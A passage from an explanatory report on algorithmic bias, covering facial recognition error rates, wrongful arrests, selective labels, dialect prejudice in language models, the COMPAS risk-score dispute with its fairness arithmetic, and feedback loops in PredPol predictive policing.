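|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so the high rate for Black people came almost entirely from women. A test that reported results by race and by sex separately would have missed this. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the program found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of White volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

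A stricter threshold for facial recognition matches would have protected innocent people but missed some correct matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces instead lobbied successfully to keep using the biased system, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The volunteers' photos were mostly clear, and the database held equal numbers of each group, so error rates in real investigations may be quite different. Who appears as a wrong candidate also depends on whom police search for. Assuming equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.70, the National Physical Laboratory calculated that Black women would make up 37 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4 percent. When it assumed that searches followed the pattern of arrests, the share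 of Black women fell to 9 percent and the share of White men rose to 29 percent.

Newer software may do better. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the developer says later versions have greatly reduced the bias. The government has bought a different program that it says can run without significant differences between groups. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of a program for live video, found no statistically significant differences at the two stricter of three thresholds. But a small test can find no significant difference even when a real one exists. At 0.85 in the table, the difference between 0.0 and 1.2 percent was too small for the laboratory to assess.

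### Wrongful arrests

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after a false face recognition match by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Neither count gives an error rate. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and mistaken arrests can easily go undocumented.

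In the most detailed cases, the software's mistake was only one cause of the arrest. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a program matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. The victims are not always Black. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes how police arrested a White woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting in Tennessee. They suspected her of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been.

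These are joint failures, since either a better match or a proper check would have prevented the arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective accused of relying on a match alone. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The complaint says the detective's department had a policy of treating matches only as leads. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that British police have a similar rule, but that inspectors found some investigators did not know about it.

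### Outcomes that nobody observed

Just as an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, a bank sees repayment only from people it lends to, and a court sees reoffending only by people it releases. This problem, known as selective labels, does harm mainly because banks and courts don't choose people at random. They choose the people who look safest, often using information that isn't recorded.

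Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer phones their employers and learns that 500 have steady jobs and 500 do not, but doesn't write this down. Ten percent of the steady workers would default, as would 40 percent of the others. The officer lends only to the steady workers, so the bank's records show a default rate of 10 percent for this kind of file. A model trained on the records will predict a 10 percent risk of default for each of the 1,000 applicants. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to everyone, 25 percent will default.

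A common remedy gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. The officer accepted half of the applicants with this file, so each accepted applicant would count twice. But the estimate stays at 10 percent, because all of the accepted applicants had steady jobs. Weighting works only if the file contains everything relevant that the officer used. Without that assumption, the bank can still calculate reliable limits, but they are too far apart to be of much use. The overall default rate would be 5 percent if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 55 percent if all of them would have.

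The bank could also lend to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. If it lent to 50 and 20 defaulted, it could estimate the rejected group's rate at 40 percent and the overall rate at 25 percent, which is correct. This costs the bank money and leaves some borrowers with debts they can't repay. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing people at random.

Researchers can instead test a model without guessing any missing outcomes by using the near-random assignment of defendants to stricter and more lenient judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of a similar 1,000. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 the model rates riskiest. If 70 of the remaining 700 reoffended,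 and 90 of the strict judge's 700 did, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method cannot evaluate a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between New York City's bail judges to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released. For example, if judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants see misconduct rates of 14, 16 and 18 percent among those they release, extending the line to 100 percent gives 20 percent. This assumes the trend stays linear above 90 percent, where there are no data. Using such estimates for each race, they found that an algorithm that did not use race would still recommend release more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

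Selective labels do not always hurt the group that faced discrimination. If loan officers held Black applicants to a higher standard on qualities the file does not record, those who got loans would be more reliable than their files suggest, and a model trained on their repayments would underestimate the risk of lending to other Black applicants with similar files. The higher standard would also leave fewer Black borrowers in the data, which could make the model less accurate for Black applicants.

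### Accurate records of an unequal world

Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that, according to a Reuters report Gebru cites, marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Perfectly accurate hiring records could still have produced this tool, because a model trained on past hiring in a male-dominated industry will learn to favor signs that an applicant is a man.

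Whether such a record is accurate depends on how people use it. A list of past hires correctly shows who was hired, but it has label bias when used as a measure of ability, much as health costs did when used as a measure of need. Recording how well employees did after they were hired might not solve this. Gebru argues that people from marginalised groups are less likely to succeed at technology companies because the environment is hostile to them. If so, even flawless records of success would favour the people the workplace already favoured. The employer would have to change the workplace or choose a different target.

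### Dialect and race in language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text contains people's prejudices. Developers then train the models further on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from giving offensive ones.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether this removes the prejudice or only hides it. They gave five models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English, without mentioning race. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. For an adjective *x*, the score was the average over all the texts of

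log [ P(*x* | African American English) / P(*x* | standard English) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", although some of them wrote mostly positive things about Black people when asked directly. Training on human ratings had reduced open prejudice but not hidden prejudice.

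The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8 percent of those who used standard English. These figures are evidence of an association in the models, but we can't use them to predict how often a real system would do harm, because no court decides cases this way.

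Research published in 2025 is more mixed. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues) found that eight models showed little bias when asked directly about social groups but still made stereotyped associations in indirect tests. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues) tested how models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

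Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the opposite direction. In simple hiring tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. Training against one bias may have produced another, but the experiment did not test this.

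These results can all be correct, because the studies used different models, prompts and signs of race. For example, a test that only changes the name on a résumé written in standard English cannot detect prejudice against a dialect. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so employers who want to know how a current model treats applicants would have to test it with the prompts they use.

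## Measuring racial bias in a classifier: the COMPAS dispute

Testing a system for racial bias requires choosing a measure, and two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same system. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a classifier developed by Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

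The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe did not publish how it calculates the scores. The company later said its pretrial risk score used only six inputs, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

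Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that judges in nine other states received risk scores of this kind at sentencing.

### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method behind its investigation *Machine Bias*. The reporters obtained the scores of 11,757 people whom Broward County had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. They searched public records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, even for a misdemeanour, but excluded traffic tickets.

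The main comparison covers 7,214 people and treats any medium or high score as a flag. A false positive is a flagged person who was not arrested again, and a false negative is an unflagged person who was. The table gives the results for Black and White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
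| False positive rate (share flagged among people with no new arrest) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (share missed among people with a new arrest) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. One of the Black defendants flagged was Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old who scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a White man with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and later went to prison for grand theft.

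Differences in age and criminal record explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

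In a random check of 400 cases in their data, the reporters found that 3.75 percent had the wrong criminal record attached. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified a more systematic mistake. The reporters left out people with no new arrest if they had less than two years of records, but kept people with a new arrest whose records were just as short. This inflates the base rates and the share of flagged people who reoffended. It does not change the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

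### The developer's reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants were rearrested, so a flag indicated a similar likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Chouldechova also found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

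COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who detained everyone with a 7 or higher would have detained women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, a practice its supreme court upheld in 2016. Northpointe also sold a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

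### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova showed that the two measures are tied together by arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the classifier catches (1 − *m*)*pN* of them. For each reoffender it catches, it also flags (1 − *v*)/*v* people who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

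false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

For example, suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend and the classifier misses 40 percent of reoffenders. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The classifier flags 500 people, including 300 reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In group B, 400 people reoffend. The classifier flags 400 people, including 240 reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 27 percent.

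By the same arithmetic, if White defendants in Broward County had kept their own *v* and *m* but had the base rate of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38 percent instead of 23.5 percent. The rest of the gap between the two groups' false positive rates arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

A developer can choose which measure to equalize, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept *v* the same for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White level, it would miss around 70 percent of Black reoffenders. A court could instead equalize both error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for Black and White defendants.

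### A theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. It concerns scores that are probabilities, and three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
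- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, so

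*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

which rearranges to

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

When the base rates differ, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs too, so the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning every prediction is certain and correct. With base rates of 50 and 40 percent and a *y* of 0.6, *x* would have to be 0.4 in the first group and about 0.27 in the second.

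When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it does not necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which would be useless to a court. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Neither was true of COMPAS, since the base rates were 51 and 39 percent and it classified about 65 percent of defendants correctly. The theorem also applies to risk estimates that people make without a computer.

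### What the label leaves out

These base rates are rates of rearrest, so they partly measure policing. Chouldechova warns that many people with no new arrest in the data may have reoffended without getting caught. In 2015, US police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. Unequal recording of offences, described earlier, can distort error rates as well as base rates.

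Suppose that in the example above, 600 people in each group actually reoffended, but police arrested 500 of them in group A and only 400 in group B. Suppose also that the classifier flagged 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, whether or not police caught them. It then flagged 360 reoffenders in each group. But it flagged 500 people in total in group A and 400 in group B, so 72 percent of flagged people in A had reoffended, compared with 90 percent in B. Measured by actual offences, the false positive rates are 35 percent in A and 10 percent in B. The classifier was therefore harsher on group A, even though 60 percent of flagged people in each group were arrested.

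Nobody knows how far this applies to Broward County, and the answer probably varies by type of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that arrests for violent crime roughly match what victims and offenders report, while police arrest Black drug offenders considerably more often than White ones. This suggests that a score for violent crime would be less affected than the general COMPAS score, which covers any misdemeanour or felony. But Black defendants in Broward County were still rearrested for violent crime more often than White defendants (21 percent compared with 12 percent).

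In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the idea that Black people commit more violent crime, citing research that controls for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood. Those controls help explain crime, but the arithmetic above depends on each group's overall rate, whatever its causes.

### The objection from differing risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates would be poor evidence of discrimination even if the labels were perfect. They think a court should detain someone when the expected benefit is at least as great as the harm. If detention does harm *c* and preventing a crime has benefit *b*, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least *c*/*b*. Applying this threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike but usually produces unequal error rates.

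For instance, suppose that every defendant has either a 20 or a 60 percent risk of reoffending, and that a court knows each defendant's risk and detains those at 60 percent. In a group of 1,000 with 500 high-risk people, 600 would not reoffend if released, and the court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In another group of 1,000 with 250 high-risk people, 700 would not reoffend, and the court detains 100 of them, a rate of 14 percent. The rates differ even though the court judged everyone's risk correctly and applied the same standard to both groups.

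Comparing false positive rates to detect discrimination runs into what economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up at the margin, when the court detains one person and releases another with the same risk. A false positive rate also includes people far from the margin, so it depends on how many high-risk people each group contains.

Forcing false positive rates to be equal can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the Broward defendants' risk of violent crime and assumed that the right threshold for detention was 25 percent. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain White defendants from a risk of 17 percent and Black defendants only from 31 percent. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its account of the consequences fits only this order.) Some White defendants with a fairly low risk would be detained,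 while releasing riskier Black defendants would mostly endanger other Black people, if crime stays largely within communities.

A developer could also equalize the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants less precise by averaging high and low risks together, the group's false positive rate fell. It reached the rate for White defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance.

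They do not consider calibration sufficient either. A bank could predict default from postcodes alone, ignoring each applicant's income and credit history. If Black and White residents of the same postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, yet the bank could use them to refuse reliable Black applicants who lived in poorer areas.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a more modest role for error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She prefers to compare groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. In her view, a difference in this ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not itself constitute it. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for each Black reoffender it missed, and about 0.8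 White defendants for each White reoffender it missed. The court in the example with exact risks would also produce unequal ratios, so these figures can justify an investigation but cannot settle whether COMPAS was unfair.

Error rates also show who is harmed by mistakes, whether or not anyone discriminated. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged people receive a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences equals the time added by a flag multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their White counterparts.

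The objection is strongest when the label measures what the court cares about. As the example with unequal arrests shows, using the same threshold for the risk of rearrest may not hold everyone to the same standard for the risk of reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting rearrest need not make it worse at predicting crime, and could correct for biased arrests. That is possible, but they acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and there are no data on undetected crime to show how large the correction should be.

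### Dividing the bias between data and model

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that 79.42 percent of the bias comes from the data and 20.58 percent from the model.

Researchers used ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores to compare how often Black people and everyone else were rated high-risk, using a ratio in which 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.48, which by their account made Black people 2.07 times as likely to be rated high-risk. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the file. Its predictions had a ratio of 0.38, or 2.66 times as likely. The distance from parity grew from 0.518 to 0.624, an increase of 20.58 percent, and they attributed that percentage to the model and the remainder to the data.

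The arithmetic does not support this split. An increase of 20.58 percent over the original gap is only 17 percent of the final gap. The result also depends on which number is the numerator of the ratio. Inverting the ratios gives 2.07 and 2.66, so the excess over parity grows from 1.07 to 1.66, and the model's share is 35 percent.

The terms "data" and "model" are also misleading. The outcomes in the "data" are scores that COMPAS had already produced, so the 79 percent includes any bias that COMPAS's own model added. The "model" is a substitute trained to imitate those scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that the test measures common models rather than COMPAS itself, though they think COMPAS probably adds at least as much bias.

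Some of the increase may come from the threshold. Suppose COMPAS rated 60 percent of people with one set of characteristics as high-risk and 40 percent of people with another. A model that assigns everyone to the more likely category would rate everyone in the first group as high-risk and no one in the second. This would exaggerate any racial difference between the two groups, and a different threshold would change the size of the effect.

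The ratio does not depend on whether anyone reoffended. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare it with a cut-off of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and works only as a crude test. With the base rates in ProPublica's table, even a perfect prediction of rearrest would have a ratio of 0.77, which is below the cut-off.

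Even with better measurements, dividing the bias into separate shares would make little sense if the data and the model produce it jointly. If a model only magnifies an existing gap, repairing the data could remove all of the bias, not 79 percent of it, because the model would have no gap to magnify. Changing the model could also remove all of it. In a second experiment, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models under a fairness constraint on the same kind of data, and one model brought the difference between the groups close to zero. If either repair can remove the whole gap, the data and the model are each responsible for 100 percent of it in one sense, which shares that add up to 100 percent cannot represent.

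That second experiment also shows that a model can produce an equal ratio by hardly distinguishing between people, much like the score that is the same for everybody. In a test sample of 1,244 people, the constrained model put about 98 percent of Black people and 99 percent of others in the same category, which the paper describes as low-risk.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that replacing these COMPAS scores with a regression trained to imitate them would have widened the racial gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that the law should not treat correcting bias that a model adds as affirmative action, which US courts restrict. Applying that argument to COMPAS would require estimating how much bias its own model adds, and that estimate would require Northpointe's formula and the records the company used to build it.

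## Decisions that select the next data: predictive policing

COMPAS scores people, but police departments have also used software to forecast which places need patrols, based on crime records. Officers record the crimes they find on those patrols, and the software uses the new records in its next forecast, which may create a feedback loop. This is also a case of selective labels, because crimes that nobody reports and no officer sees never enter the data.

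Much of the research concerns PredPol, a program from a US company of the same name that started in 2012. Almost 60 US cities were using it by 2015, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023).

### How PredPol forecasts crime

PredPol divides a city into boxes about 150 metres square and estimates the current crime rate in each one. Its method comes from earthquake forecasting. Burglars often return to the same area and gang attacks can provoke retaliation, so one crime may raise the risk of others nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the rate in box *n* at time *t* as

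*λ*<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>*n*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *θω* e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>

Here *μ*<sub>*n*</sub> is the box's background rate, which is high if the box had a lot of crime over the past year. The sum is over earlier crimes in the box, and *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time of each one. Each crime triggers *θ* others on average, and *ω* sets how quickly its influence fades.

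Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, *θ* is 0.3 and *ω* is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday raises today's rate by about 0.027, to more than double the background rate. After 30 days, the same burglary adds only 0.0015.

The program cannot observe which crimes are aftershocks. It starts with initial values for *μ*, *θ* and *ω*, estimates the probability that each earlier crime triggered each later one, uses those probabilities to revise the values, and repeats the last two steps until the values settle. In Los Angeles it did this every morning and marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates on a map for each shift. Officers visited these boxes when they were not answering calls.

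The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. In a segregated city, place can stand in for race, although the company said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems (The Markup, 2021).

### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the company's published algorithm on the Oakland police department's records of drug crime in *To predict and serve?* (2016). For comparison, they used a national health survey and a simulated population with Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

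Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each place. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all groups. The algorithm produced this result by reproducing the pattern in the records, without a feedback loop.

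To study the feedback loop, they ran the simulation again, adding 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police and including these extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it was already targeting. The simulation shows what would happen if patrols added records at that rate, but not whether they do, because the 20 percent was an assumption.

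PredPol objected that it does not use arrests or drug offences. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that their data also included drug incidents without an arrest. They chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check, and they argue that any unadjusted police records would cause similar problems. Their reply is convincing about skewed records, since few kinds of crime data are free of skew. It is less convincing about the feedback loop, whose strength depends on how many extra crimes a patrol finds. An officer who searches people on a street corner may find drugs that nobody would have reported, but householders usually notice a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby.

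### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to explain how such a loop works. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, patrols the neighbourhood it stands for, and puts the ball back.
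2. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. The goal is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose first that the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either neighbourhood. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 60 percent of days, and on average 60 percent of the new balls are red. Nothing pulls the share towards the correct 50 percent. Chance moves it around at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up, so the share gradually settles.

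The share it settles on is a random draw from a beta distribution. If the urn starts with *n*<sub>*A*</sub> red balls and *n*<sub>*B*</sub> black ones, the probability density of a long-run red share *x* is proportional to

*x*<sup>*n*<sub>*A*</sub> − 1</sup> (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*<sub>*B*</sub> − 1</sup>

With one ball of each colour, this is the same for every *x*, so A is as likely to end up with 5 percent of patrols as with 50 or 95 percent. With ten of each, the share will usually end up between 30 and 70 percent. Starting with more records reduces the effect of chance but preserves any imbalance in them. The two parts of Oakland with the most drug incidents on record had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would keep receiving about 62 percent of patrols indefinitely. An officer who instead chose between them with a fair coin toss would eventually learn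 that the rates were equal.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If the urn is half red, new red and black balls are added in a ratio of 10 to 11, so 47.6 percent of new balls are red. As the red share falls, the officer visits A less often. When the urn is 40 percent red, only 37.7 percent of new balls are red. The share of red is always smaller among new balls than in the urn, so it can settle only at zero, when A receives no patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B, although B has only 52.4 percent of the crime.

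In this model, the neighbourhood that ends up with the patrols does have more crime, but its share of the patrols is larger than its share of the crime. If officers record a smaller share of the crimes in one neighbourhood than in another, the patrols go to the one with more *recorded* crime per visit, even if it has less crime.

The theorem also describes a limit that may take a very long time to approach. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black balls. An urn that started with 100 of each would need about 200,000 black balls before B received two-thirds of patrols, and one officer would take thousands of years to add that many.

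Discarding old records speeds this up, because each new record then has more effect. PredPol uses only a limited period of past data, which Ensign and colleagues simulated by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They used the survey-based estimates of drug use in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with the higher estimate.

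### What residents' reports change

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is on patrol nearby, so their calls add balls for both areas every day. Let A be the quieter Oakland area, with 2.82 incidents a day, and B the busier one, with 3.69. Suppose the police give equal weight to crimes that officers find and crimes that residents report, and that both occur in proportion to the true rate. If A's share of patrols is *x*, the average number of new balls per day is

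for A: ½ × 2.82 × *x* + ½ × 2.82 = 1.41(1 + *x*)

for B: ½ × 3.69 × (1 − *x*) + ½ × 3.69 = 1.845(2 − *x*)

In each line, the term with *x* comes from patrols and the other from residents. The share of patrols stops changing when A's share of the new balls equals *x*:

1.41(1 + *x*) / [1.41(1 + *x*) + 1.845(2 − *x*)] = *x*

This rearranges to

0.435*x*² − 3.69*x* + 1.41 = 0

The solutions are about 0.40 and 8.08, but a share cannot exceed 1, so only 0.40 is possible. B therefore receives about 60 percent of patrols, when its proportionate share would be 56.7 percent. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more. If A is instead a randomly chosen part of Oakland with 2.36 incidents a day, B receives about 66 percent of patrols, when its proportionate share would be 61 percent.

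Ensign and colleagues emphasise that residents' reports reduce the distortion without removing it. They are right, but an excess of 3 to 5 percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one area. The result depends on residents in both areas reporting crime equally readily, an assumption built into the model. The researchers also simulated PredPol itself, in 300 runs of one year each. When its only data were crimes that officers found, the division of patrols varied greatly between runs. PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included residents' reports.

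### Discarding records to break the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records that the forecasting program receives, without changing the program itself. When the officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball has the other neighbourhood's colour. If A receives 90 percent of patrols, the police keep records of 10 percent of the crimes that officers find in A and 90 percent of those they find in B.

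Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either neighbourhood. In 1,000 days, 900 visits to A turn up 90 crimes and 100 visits to B turn up 10. After filtering, about 9 records remain from each neighbourhood, which matches their equal crime rates.

The same method works when the rates differ. The chance of adding a record for A on a given day is *x* × *λ*<sub>*A*</sub> × (1 − *x*), and for B it is (1 − *x*) × *λ*<sub>*B*</sub> × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the records accumulate in the ratio of the true rates, *λ*<sub>*A*</sub> to *λ*<sub>*B*</sub>.

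In the example, the police discard 82 of 100 records. They could instead keep them all and give each crime less weight the more often officers patrol the place where they found it. Survey statisticians do the same when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The repair keeps all residents' reports because they do not depend on patrols. In the Oakland simulations, the repair led both the urn and PredPol to divide patrols roughly correctly, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy.

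The repair requires that the police know how likely each area was to receive a patrol, and that every area have some chance of one. A daily list of the top 20 boxes does not guarantee every area a chance, and no weighting can recover crimes from a place that officers never visit. Officers must also find the same share of crimes wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one neighbourhood, the repair corrects only for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the repair might fail if recorded crime does not track true crime.

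### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately mapped boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

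In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the trial to compare arrests by race and found no significant difference between the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, for instance, Black people accounted for 66.4 percent of arrests of Black, Latino and White people on the analysts' days and 67.3 percent on the algorithm's days.

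Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. The table adjusts the North Hollywood figures for an unequal number of days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analysts' days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's days |
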